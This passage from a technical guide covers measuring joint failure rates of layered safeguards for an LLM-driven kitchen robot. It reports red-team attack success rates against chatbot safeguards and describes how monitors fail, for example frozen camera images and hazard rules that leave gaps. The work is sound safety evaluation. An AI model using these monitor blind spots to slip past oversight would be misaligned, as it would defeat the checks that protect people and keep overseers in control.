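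The main text describes the scorer as independent of the safety layer, but according to the appendix, it replays each recorded movement through the same compiled rules. It is independent of the layer's decisions during the run, but it uses the same definition of a hazard. This ablation therefore cannot detect a hazard that the rules omit, because the scorer records no violation for it with or without safeguards.

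Another test in the same paper replayed 70 unsafe scenarios, 16 of which needed kinds of rule that the system doesn't have, such as rules for tracking a reaction that gives off heat. Every version of the system missed those 16, including one built from human-written labels. Any two safeguards that use this rule library would therefore both miss at least those 16 scenarios (23%), however differently their developers train the models that translate the rules.

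### Repeating the test without safeguards

The unprotected run in an ablation provides the denominator and can also show how much of a correlation comes from the test itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed use it for both purposes in their study of chatbot defences.

They tested seven safeguards around an open chatbot, Vicuna-7B:

- a separate guard model that classifies requests and answers
- two classifiers that read the chatbot's internal activity, at different depths
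- two statistical filters on the text of the request
- an added instruction that encourages refusal
- a method that answers several altered copies of the request and follows the majority

An automated red-team program then tried to obtain harmful answers to 100 requests. It attacked each safeguard separately and the bare chatbot, three times each with fresh random seeds. An independent language model graded the answers.

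The three repeats against the bare chatbot are the most useful part of the design. For each pair of repeats, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated φ between the two lists of successful requests, getting 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with a mean of 0.620. None of these runs had a safeguard, so this correlation comes entirely from the requests, the chatbot, the red-team program and the grader.

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, and no pair was distinguishable from the baseline. Only five pairs exceeded 0.620, by at most 0.026, while the baseline's own three values span 0.094. A φ of 0.6 is still a large correlation, so the safeguards aren't independent, but the experiment can't attribute the correlation to weaknesses shared by any particular pair. The difficulty of the requests accounted for most of it, as the previous section described.

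The number of repeats also affected the result. After two repeats, no pair exceeded the baseline. The third repeat lowered the baseline by 0.038, and five pairs then slightly exceeded it. The grader added noise by changing its verdict on 4.7% of repeated pairs of judgements. A human check of 618 difficult or sampled answers also found more harmful ones than the grader had. With the human labels, the baseline changed to 0.594 and no pair exceeded it.

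Most of the safeguards barely changed the red-team program's success rate. The program succeeded on 74% of attempts against the bare chatbot, 72% to 75% against five of the safeguards, 65% against the majority method and 3% against the guard model. As the previous section showed, safeguards that never intervene look perfectly correlated, so the test needs the unprotected system as a control.

That control also exposes safeguards that mostly block attempts that would have failed anyway. On a second chatbot, which refuses more readily, one of the activity classifiers blocked 514 of 800 requests. The results with the classifier still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected chatbot, because most of the blocked requests would have failed without it. A robot monitor that often stops the arm when no harm would have followed would have the same flaw, and its high stop rate would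 make it look more protective than it is.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared two estimates of what gets past a stack. The composed estimate counts the requests that succeeded against every member when each was tested separately. The assembled estimate comes from testing the members running together.

| Stack | Composed | Assembled | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
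| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two activity classifiers | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Activity classifier and refusal instruction | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Text filter and majority method | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The composed estimate was too low for the six-member stack and all four pairs. No pair did better than its best member. The six safeguards together improved on the best single one by about 7 points, while the composed estimate predicted 17.

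Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the members interact in ways that separate tests can't reveal. Variation between runs would also produce a gap, because a request enters the composed estimate for a pair only if it succeeds in two separate runs, and some requests succeed in only one. By the φ formula, two runs against the bare chatbot, each with a 74% success rate and correlated at 0.62, would both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 67% of requests. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore have a composed estimate of about 67%. Three of the four pairs had 65% or 67%, so the gap for those pairs doesn't require any interaction.

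The evidence for interaction is stronger on harmless requests, where no red-team search adds variation. The seven-member stack refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that no member refused alone. Two members change how the chatbot generates its answer, so the chatbot and the remaining safeguards no longer receive the same input as in their separate tests.

The ranking of the safeguards also depended on the test. A second red-team program, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts, succeeded less often than the first against the bare chatbot and six of the safeguards. Against the guard model, it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first program. An ablation with only the first program would have made the guard model look almost sufficient by itself. A robot tester who uses only one set of hazards could overestimate a scene monitor in the same way.

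The experimental design can be used on robots, but the measured values don't carry over. The kitchen team could run the unprotected robot three times on every starting scene and calculate φ between the runs' harmful outcomes. The team would then compare each safeguard's runs with that baseline, and compare the assembled stack with a composed estimate that allows for variation between runs. The method works only if safeguards fail often enough to measure. On the second chatbot, the red-team program rarely succeeded, which made the baseline unstable, and none of 300 attempts got past the seven-member stack.

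### Injecting faults into a robot

Ablation shows which layers contribute, and fault injection can show why layers fail together. The checklist of things that safeguards may share provides the faults. For the kitchen robot, these include a blurred or blocked camera, a wrong object label, missing text in the hazard list, a delay, and an outage at the company that hosts the plan checker. The procedure is as follows:

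1. Write down which safeguards receive the damaged item, and through which route. The kitchen camera reaches the monitor directly and reaches the checker through the planner's description of the scene.
2. Choose a set of staged hazards and run them without the fault as a control.
3. Run the same scenes with the same random seeds and inject one fault at a chosen strength and time.
4. Log the fault that actually occurred, since it may differ from the one requested.
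5. Record every safeguard's verdict without letting any of them act, and count the joint misses.
6. Repeat the run with the safeguards acting, to see whether the assembled robot reaches a safe state.

*Alpha* (Joy, 2026) shows why the fourth step is necessary. Joy injected faults into a simulated arm that picks up a block and places it elsewhere. To imitate a slow camera, he requested delays of about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. The simulation had stored only half a second of history when the planner asked for the scene, so every run had a delay of 0.5 seconds. Someone who plotted success against the requested delay would have concluded that longer delays do no harm.

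The grip-slip fault had a similar problem. Joy found that drawing a random number at every simulation step made the grip slip every time, whatever the setting, so he changed the code to draw once per lift. At the lowest setting, his formula gives a 38% chance of slipping, but the text lists 27%. The observed rate was 40%, but five episodes per planner at each setting are too few to tell which probability applied.

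Joy's control is worth copying. A language model and a simple scripted planner each ran 75 episodes with identical scenes and seeds. With camera delay, grip slip, unreachable positions, or delay and slip together, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 episodes. The faults themselves therefore caused the failures, not the language model's planning. When the text of the plan was corrupted, the language model's planner completed none of its 15 episodes, because a format check rejects damaged plans and ends the task. The scripted planner, which doesn't use that text format, completed all 15.

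For a safety estimate, those 15 failures do not count as misses, because the robot stopped before it moved. Joy measures task success and logs safety events separately. It counts a collision as violent only above 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Much lighter contact can injure a person, so a study of joint misses would need a force limit suited to people.

### What camera faults do to learned robot policies

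A camera fault can blind the safeguards and make the robot more dangerous at the same time. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, measured the second effect in two policies that turn images and instructions into movement, π0.5 and GR00T. Each policy used one camera that views the scene and another on the robot's wrist. The experimenters either replaced one camera's image with black or froze it at the last frame. For π0.5 with a wrist-camera fault from the start of the episode, the results in simulation were:

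| | No fault | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Moved another object by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Sustained contact force above 100 newtons | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Black and frozen camera images both ruin the task, but only frozen images make the arm hit things hard. A test that used black images to represent every camera failure would underestimate the number of hazards. GR00T showed the same contrast, exceeding a speed limit in 3.3% of episodes with a black wrist image and 82.0% with a frozen one. However, after the gripper had closed, objects fell more often when the wrist image went black than when it froze.

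For about the first second after the wrist image froze, the arm's commands pointed in almost the same direction as with a working camera. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, they bore no relation to the correct direction. This suggests using a timer to stop the robot when images stop updating, which would have roughly a second to act before the movement starts to go wrong. A scene monitor checking the frozen image would detect nothing unusual.

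Suh and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real arm, with ten trials per condition. With no camera fault, it placed a block in a bowl in all ten trials. It succeeded in nine trials when the scene camera's image was black, five when that image was frozen, and none with either wrist-camera fault. In two of the nine successes with a black image, the arm touched something it should have avoided, which a measure of task success alone would have missed. In simulation, a frozen image tended to push joints towards their limits, but the real arm did not consistently repeat this. Testers should therefore check simulated fault effects on the physical robot before relying on them.

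The effects of a fault can also outlast it. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes robots that ran with a locked joint and then continued with the joint working normally. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot recovered and completed its task. A test that stops recording when the fault ends would miss any later hazards, and one that injects only brief faults may never produce them.

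None of these three studies measures joint misses between two safeguards. They show how faults change a robot's behaviour, which is one input to a joint miss rate.

### From fault frequencies to a joint rate

The results of fault injection are conditional: they show how often the safeguards miss together *if* the fault is present. Suppose the kitchen team injects six faults and stages the same 200 hazards under each:

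| Fault | Checker misses | Monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred camera | 50 | 70 | 30 (15%) |
| Frozen camera | 140 | 150 | 120 (60%) |
| Wrong object label in the planner's text | 120 | 16 | 14 (7%) |
| Part of the shared hazard list missing | 90 | 80 | 60 (30%) |
| Two-second delay | 20 | 110 | 18 (9%) |
| Checker's provider offline, robot carries on | 200 | 16 | 16 (8%) |

The wrong label makes the checker fail in most cases but leaves the monitor at its usual 8% miss rate, because the monitor works from images. The frozen camera and the missing part of the hazard list affect both safeguards most and produce the highest joint miss rates. The number in the last row is for a robot that carries on when the checker doesn't answer. It falls to zero if the robot stops instead.

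Averaging the six percentages would be wrong, because the faults are not equally common. The weight of each condition is the number of hazardous demands that arise under it, so the team needs two more figures: how many hours the robot spends in each condition, and how many hazardous demands arise per hour. With *h* for the hours, *d* for the demands per hour and *j* for the joint miss rate in each condition:

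joint miss rate = sum of (*h* × *d* × *j*) / sum of (*h* × *d*)

Here are invented figures for 10,000 hours of use. The joint miss rate without a fault is 3%, taken from the original kitchen test. The demand rate with a frozen camera is 20 times the normal rate, close to the ratio of 42.7% to 2.0% in the simulated wrist-camera test.

| Condition | Hours | Hazardous demands per hour | Hazardous demands | Joint miss rate | Joint misses |
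|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 9,500 | 0.1 | 950 | 3% | 28.5 |
| Blurred camera | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 15% | 6.0 |
| Frozen camera | 10 | 2.0 | 20 | 60% | 12.0 |
| Wrong object label | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 7% | 2.1 |
| Hazard list incomplete | 60 | 0.1 | 6 | 30% | 1.8 |
| Two-second delay | 80 | 0.1 | 8 | 9% | 0.7 |
| Provider offline | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 8% | 0.4 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,059 | 4.9% | 51.5 |

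The joint miss rate is 4.9% instead of 3%. The frozen camera accounts for nearly a quarter of the joint misses, although the camera is frozen only 0.1% of the time. If the team had assumed that hazards are equally frequent in every condition, they would have estimated 3.6%.

The table also helps to choose repairs. A timer that reliably stops the robot when the image freezes would remove 12 joint misses and bring the rate down to 3.7%. Halving the joint misses in fault-free operation would bring it down to 3.5%, which is only slightly lower, and would probably be much harder to do.

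The *hours* column is the weak point. Injection tests can't supply it, because the testers choose how often each fault occurs. The figures have to come from maintenance records, network logs or earlier robots, and rare faults leave few records. The overall rate is 3.9% if the camera freezes for 1 hour in 10,000, but 13% if it freezes for 100. The team should report a range for any fault whose frequency it doesn't know well.

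The sum also assumes that faults occur one at a time. Six faults make 15 pairs, and testing them all takes many trials, so it makes sense to begin with pairs that could share a cause. A congested network, for example, could cause both the two-second delay and the lost connection to the provider. Joy's only combined test pairs camera delay with grip slip, which have no obvious common cause. In the kitchen, the first pair to test is probably the provider outage with the frozen camera, if images and verdicts travel over the same household network. During the outage alone, the monitor still catches 92% of hazards, but with a frozen image it missed 150 of 200.

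## Bounding rare joint failures from limited robot testing

The kitchen robot's two safeguards miss the same hazard often enough for testers to count the cases. A better stack might get through every trial without a joint miss, but its joint miss rate would probably still be above zero. The team would then have to work out how high that rate could be, given that the trials produced no joint misses.

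### What a run without joint misses can establish

Suppose the joint miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials pass without a joint miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

If the true rate were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing at least one joint miss in the trials would have been more than 95%. The table gives the approximate number of trials for three target rates, and the robot time for a run with no joint misses if each trial takes five minutes including the reset.

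| Rate to support | Trials if none is a joint miss | Trials if one is | Trials if two are | Robot time with no joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 2,500 hours |

At eight hours a day, 2,500 hours is more than 300 working days.

A stack that meets its target can still fail the test. If its true joint miss rate is 0.5%, half the claimed limit of 1%, it will get through 300 trials without a joint miss only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of doing so, it would need a true rate of about 0.017%, nearly 60 times lower than the limit. A team that expects an occasional joint miss should therefore plan for the larger trial counts in the table.

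The bound assumes that the trials are independent and cover a realistic mix of demands. If the 300 trials are 30 scenes staged ten times each, and every repeat of a scene gives the same result, the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step of a language-model agent depends on earlier steps, so standard bounds don't apply when steps are counted as trials. Counting one outcome per hazard in each episode avoids much of this problem.

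The stack also has to stay the same throughout the test. If a joint miss occurs on trial 290 and the developers retrain the monitor, the 289 clean trials apply only to the old stack. Restarting the test is legitimate, but each restart gives the stack another chance to pass by luck. A stack with a true joint-miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a 300-trial test, and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts if the fixes don't change that rate.

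### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an aircraft computer that is allowed a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy would take 1.1 million years, on average, to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

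Finding and fixing faults during testing makes software better, but with diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper's explanation is that frequent faults show up early, so the remaining ones are rare and removing each of them helps little. Joint misses should follow the same pattern. The paper also warns that a bad fix can increase the failure rate by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long period of running without trouble.

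Redundancy appears to offer a way around this if the redundant parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote once a second, each wrong once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, the probability that the system fails within an hour is about 10⁻⁸, although no test has measured a failure rate below one in a million. Without assuming independence, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to about 10⁻².

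A long test may not reveal which is the case. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they took this as evidence of independence, they would estimate a failure probability about 300 times too low. The same mistake is possible at the scale of a robot test. Two safeguards that each miss 1% of hazards would jointly miss 0.01% if they were independent. If the true joint rate is ten times higher, 300 trials will still show no joint miss 74% of the time.

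Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove a model of joint failure but can never confirm it at very low rates. A correlation estimated on frequent misses may not hold for rare ones, and checking whether it does takes as many trials as measuring the joint failure rate directly. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing, yet recommends such testing most strongly for its highest integrity level.

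They find one favourable case. A system that receives an input only once a month, and that can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, would need 16 days of testing to reach the aircraft target. A safeguard that faces few hazardous demands has some of this advantage, which is a reason to count misses per demand. But a simulated kitchen episode takes far longer than a tenth of a second, and someone also has to determine whether the robot caused harm.

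### What solo tests can establish

Testers often have a solo miss rate for each safeguard and no joint test. For two redundant safeguards, the solo rates leave a range of possible joint rates, as in the kitchen table:

max(0, *p*_A + *p*_B − 1) ≤ *p*_AB ≤ min(*p*_A, *p*_B)

Two safeguards can't both miss more often than the better one misses, whatever their correlation, so the team can claim that upper limit immediately. The lower limit is zero unless the two miss rates add up to more than 100%. The kitchen monitor missed 80 of 1,000 demands, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 9.6% on its own miss rate and therefore on the joint rate. With three safeguards, measuring how often any two miss together can lower the upper limit further, because all three can't miss together more often than those two do.

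To claim a lower joint failure rate from tests of each safeguard alone, the team has to assume something about how much the safeguards' failures overlap. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculated how much testing that assumption saves for automated cars in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. Their experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but the arithmetic applies to any pair of safeguards.

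One estimate is that showing a car's vision system to be safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. If the car had two independent vision systems and either could detect a hazard, each would need to meet only the square root of the target error rate. The total would drop to 52 million images, about 28,700 times fewer. If the two systems' errors had a correlation of 0.01, the reduction would be at most 100-fold.

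The saving shrinks because, by the φ formula, two safeguards with the same small miss rate *p* jointly miss about φ*p* + *p*² of demands. Once φ is larger than *p*, the first term dominates, and the joint rate falls only in proportion to *p*. The numbers below are for a robot stack with a target of 0.01%, and they allow for separate test sets and the chance of error in either test.

| φ | Solo miss rate each safeguard must show | Trials for both, with no misses | Saving over 30,000 joint trials |
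|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 740 | 41 times |
| 0.01 | 0.62% | 1,190 | 25 times |
| 0.1 | 0.10% | 7,450 | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 0.03% | 22,200 | 1.4 times |

The team also has to know φ. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving that the correlation is low enough to justify the full saving takes about as many images as testing the whole system directly.

They then measured correlations between pairs of small networks that classify images of letters or everyday objects. With the same training data, φ was between 0.71 and 0.74, regardless of architecture or random starting weights. Separate training data lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66. Training two networks to avoid each other's mistakes brought it below 0.3, but their average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Groups of five networks that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had an average correlation of about 0.25. Gottschalk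 and colleagues expected at most a tenfold saving from the lowest correlations they found. These are toy tasks and the networks are old, so the values are weak evidence about a current plan checker and scene monitor.

### A bound for a robot that needs every layer

The caregiver robot that Bensalem and colleagues describe needs a different calculation, because it is safe only if its policy, surroundings and motion checks all hold. They assign the layers illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which are failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, and give four formulas for the probability that the robot is safe:

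| Formula | Described as | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three success probabilities, minus 2 | Lower bound | 0.770 |
| The same, plus the rate at which each pair fails together (2% for each of three pairs) | Lower bound | 0.830 |
| One minus the probability that at least one layer fails | Exact | 0.826 |
| Product of each layer's success probability, given that the earlier layers held | Exact | 0.857 |

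The value of 0.770 is a true lower bound because it covers the worst case for this robot, in which no two layers fail on the same occasion and the failures add up to 23%.

The formula gives an upper bound, not a lower bound, so its value of 0.830 is larger than the exact value of 0.826 in the next row. Adding the three failure rates counts an occasion twice if two layers fail, and the pair correction removes the extra count. If all three fail, the sum counts the occasion three times and the pair correction subtracts it three times, so the formula treats it as safe. Bensalem and colleagues set the rate of triple failure at 0.4%, which is the difference between the two values. The formula is exact only if the three layers never all fail together.

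A correct lower bound from the same inputs subtracts the largest possible triple-failure rate. The three layers can't all fail together more often than any pair does, so that rate is at most 2%, and the probability that the robot is safe is at least 0.81.

The error grows with the overlap. Bensalem and colleagues say their formula remains a lower bound until the pair rate reaches 7.7%, but no pair that includes the policy check can fail together more than 5% of the time. At a pair rate of 5%, the formula gives 0.92 and the exact value is 0.87, although the check on the surroundings alone limits safety to 0.90.

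The two "exact" values disagree because their inputs cannot both be true of the same robot. The product uses a probability of 0.94 that the surroundings check holds when the policy check has held. Together with the solo rates, this implies that the two checks fail together 4.3% of the time, more than double the 2% in the other calculation. A reader can test any such set of figures by working out the joint failure rate that the conditional probabilities imply.

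Bensalem and colleagues caution that a higher rate of joint failure raises their second figure even as the real risk increases. If each layer's own failure rate is fixed, the risk would increase for redundant layers, but in their system more overlap means fewer occasions on which something goes wrong. If any one of the three layers could have prevented the harm, the relevant number would be the rate at which all three fail together, 0.4%, ten times the 0.04% that independence predicts.

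### Testing one safeguard only where the other misses

Most random robot trials of redundant safeguards are wasted on demands that the first safeguard already catches. The joint miss rate is the plan checker's miss rate times the monitor's miss rate on the demands that the checker misses. Because the checker takes only text as input, the team can run it on thousands of plans without moving a robot, then use robot trials to test the monitor on the plans that the checker misses.

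Take a variant of the kitchen example in which the monitor turns out to cover the checker's weaknesses:

1. Draw 1,000 hazardous scenes from the expected mix and run the checker on the robot's plan for each. It misses 100.
2. Stage those 100 scenes on the real robot with the monitor running. The monitor catches all of them.
3. Calculate an upper bound for the monitor's miss rate on these scenes. At 97.5% confidence, it is 3.6%.
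4. Calculate an upper bound for the checker's miss rate. At 97.5% confidence, 100 misses in 1,000 give 12.0%.
5. Multiply the two bounds, which gives 0.43%. Each has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the result holds with at least 95% confidence.

If the team had instead run its 100 robot trials on random hazardous scenes and also seen no joint miss, the bound would be about 3%. Reaching 0.43% would take about 690 random trials.

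In this case the team can get a slightly lower bound. It has tested every scene the checker missed, and the other 900 can't be joint misses, so none of the 1,000 demands is a joint miss. The simple formula then gives a bound of 0.3%. The product is necessary when the robot can test only a sample of the misses. For example, if the checker misses 1,000 of 10,000 scenes and the team stages a random 100 of them, the product bound is 0.38%. Screening ten times as many scenes hardly lowers the product bound, because the 100 robot trials now limit it.

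Screening scenes offline with a checker cuts the number of robot trials needed by a factor of roughly one divided by the checker's miss rate, so screening with the better safeguard cuts more trials, if its offline verdicts are reliable. If a checker missed only 1% of demands, finding 100 misses would take 10,000 scenes, but 100 robot trials on those misses without a joint failure would bound the joint failure rate at 0.03%.

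The method fails if the checker's verdicts on the robot differ from its offline verdicts. Suppose a language-model checker would reverse its verdict on 2% of the 900 scenes it caught offline. Those 18 scenes would be new misses, and nobody would have tested the monitor on them. If the monitor also missed all 18, the joint miss rate would be 1.8%, four times the team's reported bound. Running the checker several times offline and counting a scene as missed if any run misses it would help, as would repeating some of the caught scenes on the robot to look for changed verdicts.

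The method also assumes that the staged version of a scene contains whatever made the checker miss it, such as the same odd wording in the plan. It assumes too that the monitor's developers did not tune it on the 100 scenes, since that would make them training data instead of evidence. Finally, the method treats both safeguards as vetoes and doesn't cover any new plan that follows a rejection, so the team still has to test the assembled stack.

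### Making joint misses more common in simulation

Simulation is cheap enough to search for rarer failures, and statisticians have standard techniques for doing this without losing the link to real frequencies.

**Importance sampling** stages difficult scenes more often than they occur, then reduces their weight in the result. Suppose that one hazardous demand in 1,000 combines dim light with a person reaching across the counter, and that both safeguards miss 20% of these. If they never fail together elsewhere, the joint miss rate is 0.02%, and 15,000 random simulations would produce only about three joint misses. The team instead proceeds as follows:

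1. Make half of 200 simulated scenes the dim, crowded kind, so that 100 of the 200 are difficult.
2. Give each scene a weight equal to its real share divided by its share of the test. A difficult scene gets 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002, and an ordinary one gets 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2.
3. Add up the weights of the joint misses and divide by 200. With 20 joint misses, all in difficult scenes, the result is 20 × 0.002 / 200, or 0.02%.

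The estimate is right only because the team guessed correctly where the joint misses were. The 100 ordinary scenes represent 99.9% of real demands, and 100 scenes without a joint miss can only show that the rate there is below about 3%. One joint miss in an ordinary scene would raise the estimate from 0.02% to 1.02%. Until that happens, the usual standard error looks small because it is calculated from data that contain no such misses. Importance sampling is therefore good at measuring a known weakness but poor at ruling out others. Correct weights also require knowing how often difficult scenes really occur. If they are three times as common as the team thought, the true rate is three times the estimate.

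**Splitting** divides a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It suits hazards that develop gradually, such as an arm moving towards a child. The team starts with plans that the checker has wrongly approved, because the checker checks each plan only once, before the movement begins.

1. Choose stages on the way to harm. Here they are the arm coming within 30 centimetres of the child, then within 10 centimetres, then touching the child, all without the monitor stopping it.
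2. Run 1,000 simulations. In 100 of them the arm reaches 30 centimetres.
3. Save the complete state of those 100 runs and start 1,000 new ones from them. In 80 the arm reaches 10 centimetres.
4. Repeat from the saved 10-centimetre states. In 50 of 1,000 runs the arm touches the child.
5. Multiply the fractions: 0.1 × 0.08 × 0.05 is 0.04%. This is the monitor's miss rate on the plans that the checker missed. With a checker miss rate of 10%, the joint miss rate is 0.004%.

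The team used 3,000 runs. If every run had started from the beginning, the team would have expected about one contact, which is too few for a useful estimate.

Splitting needs some randomness after each restart, from the child's movement, the sensors or the model's output. Otherwise every copy of a saved state ends the same way. The saved state also has to include the monitor's memory of earlier images, or the restarted monitor will behave differently from one that has run for the whole episode. If most of the final contacts descend from two or three of the original runs, the estimate rests on two or three cases, however many copies the team made. Splitting doesn't help with hazards that skip the stages. For example, stages based on distance to a child don't help estimate how often the robot will pour drain cleaner into a pan.

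**Extreme-value extrapolation** uses near misses to estimate the rate of a failure that nobody has seen. Suppose both safeguards give a danger score from 0 to 1 and act above 0.5. A joint miss occurs when the higher of the two scores is 0.5 or below, so the team records the higher score on each demand. In 2,000 demands the team sees no joint miss, but the higher score is below 0.7 on 100 of them (5%). The team fits a curve, usually a generalised Pareto distribution, to how far those 100 scores fall below 0.7, and extends it to 0.5.

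Suppose the 100 scores are on average 0.04 below 0.7. The result still depends on the shape of the curve, which a single parameter controls:

| Shape parameter | Chance that a score below 0.7 falls to 0.5 | Estimated joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (the curve ends at a fixed limit) | 0.013% | 0.0006% |
| 0 (exponential) | 0.67% | 0.034% |
| 0.2 (a longer tail) | 1.7% | 0.087% |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. The standard error of the shape parameter with 100 points is about 0.1, so it would be hard to tell these curves apart using the data. The zero-failure formula, which doesn't require fitting a curve, gives a bound of 0.15% from the same 2,000 demands.

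A more basic objection, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some measurable stress has become too great. Extrapolation works for a bridge under increasing load, and it might work for a camera in fading light if the monitor's score falls steadily as the image darkens. But a checker that doesn't connect a sealed can with an explosion may give the plan a confidently safe score, with no near misses beforehand. A curve fitted to ordinary scenes contains no information about such cases. The method is most credible when the team can name the quantity that makes the hazard harder and has checked that both scores respond to it smoothly.

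### Correcting a simulator with real trials

All these techniques estimate the joint miss rate *in the simulator*. More simulated runs make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to the real robot's rate. In Suh and colleagues' camera tests, for example, the real arm did not consistently behave like the simulated one.

Paired trials can correct the bias. The team stages some of the simulated scenes on the real robot, compares the two outcomes scene by scene, and adds the average difference to the simulator's result:

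corrected rate = simulated rate + average of (real outcome − simulated outcome)

An outcome is 1 for a joint miss and 0 otherwise. In an invented example, the team runs 10,000 simulations and finds 300 joint misses, or 3%. It picks 200 of these scenes at random, including ones where nothing went wrong, and stages them on the robot:

| | Real joint miss | No real joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated joint miss** | 5 | 1 |
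| **No simulated joint miss** | 3 | 191 |

The real robot had two more joint misses than the simulator in 200 trials, an average difference of 1 percentage point. Adding this to the simulator's overall rate of 3% gives a corrected rate of 4%. The real trials alone give the same rate, 8 in 200, because the simulator's rate in those trials happened to equal its overall rate. The corrected estimate is more precise, with a standard error of about 1.0 percentage points compared with 1.4 for the real trials alone. The simulations therefore improve precision as much as about 175 extra robot trials would.

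The gain depends on how often the simulator and the robot agree on individual scenes. A simulator with the right overall rate but joint misses in the wrong scenes adds noise and can make the corrected estimate less precise than the real trials alone. To limit this, teams commonly multiply the simulator's contribution to both terms of the formula by a factor between 0 and 1, using a lower factor when agreement is worse. A factor of 0 ignores the simulator. The correction stays valid if the team fixes the factor in advance or estimates it from separate data.

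For rare joint misses, pairing has the same limit as ordinary testing. Suppose the simulator gives a rate of 0.01% and all 200 paired scenes agree. The average difference and its calculated standard error are both zero, so the corrected estimate is 0.01% with apparently almost no uncertainty. But even with 200 agreeing pairs, up to 1.5% of scenes could produce a joint miss on the real robot and not in the simulator. The supportable upper bound is therefore about 1.5%, or 150 times the estimate. A team could lower it by assuming something about the simulator's accuracy, for instance in a Bayesian calculation, but the claim would then depend on that assumption.

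Choosing pairs deliberately helps with part of this. If the team stages the scenes where the simulator shows joint misses, it learns how many of those misses also happen on the robot and can remove the false ones from the estimate. Finding joint misses that occur only on the robot takes trials in scenes where the simulator shows none. As with importance sampling, the team has to record how it chose the scenes and weight them accordingly.

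Even well-chosen paired trials differ from real use, because a team can't stage every hazard on a real robot. It will use a mannequin instead of a child and a cold pan instead of a hot one. If the monitor detects people partly by their movement, it may miss the mannequin and catch the child. If the mannequin always stands in the open, the monitor may instead catch the mannequin and miss the child. The paired trials then correct the simulator towards a laboratory with a mannequin, and the team has to argue separately that the result holds for a kitchen with a child.

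## Turning the estimate into a failure-rate claim and keeping it valid

A buyer or regulator usually wants one failure rate with a stated confidence, and wants to know how long it will stay valid. By now the kitchen team has a checklist score, recorded verdicts, ablation runs, fault-injection results and some robot trials. Much of this evidence overlaps, so adding it together would overstate how much the team knows.

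### Using each piece of evidence once

The verdict logs and the ablation runs came from the same 1,000 starting scenes, and each showed 30 joint misses. A team that pooled them as 60 in 2,000 would narrow its 95% interval from 2.0–4.3% to about 2.3–3.8% without testing any new hazards.

The checklist can cause a similar mistake. The kitchen robot scored badly for its shared camera, but the 30 joint misses already include the camera's effect, since better lighting removed 16 of them. Raising the measured rate to allow for the camera would count that effect twice. Lowering the rate because the two safeguards run on different computers would also be double counting.

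The simplest protection is to give each source one job:

| Evidence | Its job |
|---|---|
| Checklist | Decides which faults and scenes to stage, and adds nothing to the number |
| Recorded verdicts | Give the joint miss rate in simulation |
| Ablation runs | Check that the assembled stack behaves as the verdicts predict, and replace them if it doesn't |
| Fault injection | Gives the rates for rare conditions, after the team removes any such conditions from the main count |
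| Paired robot trials | Correct the simulator |
| Final robot trials | Test the finished claim on scenes that nobody has used before |

The 200 paired trials that corrected the simulator therefore can't also serve as the final test.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The first five rows describe what the team believes before the final trials. Bayesian inference combines such beliefs with new data, but it normally requires a *prior*, a full probability distribution over possible joint miss rates. Few people can justify a full distribution, and when the trials produce no failures, the result depends heavily on the one they chose.

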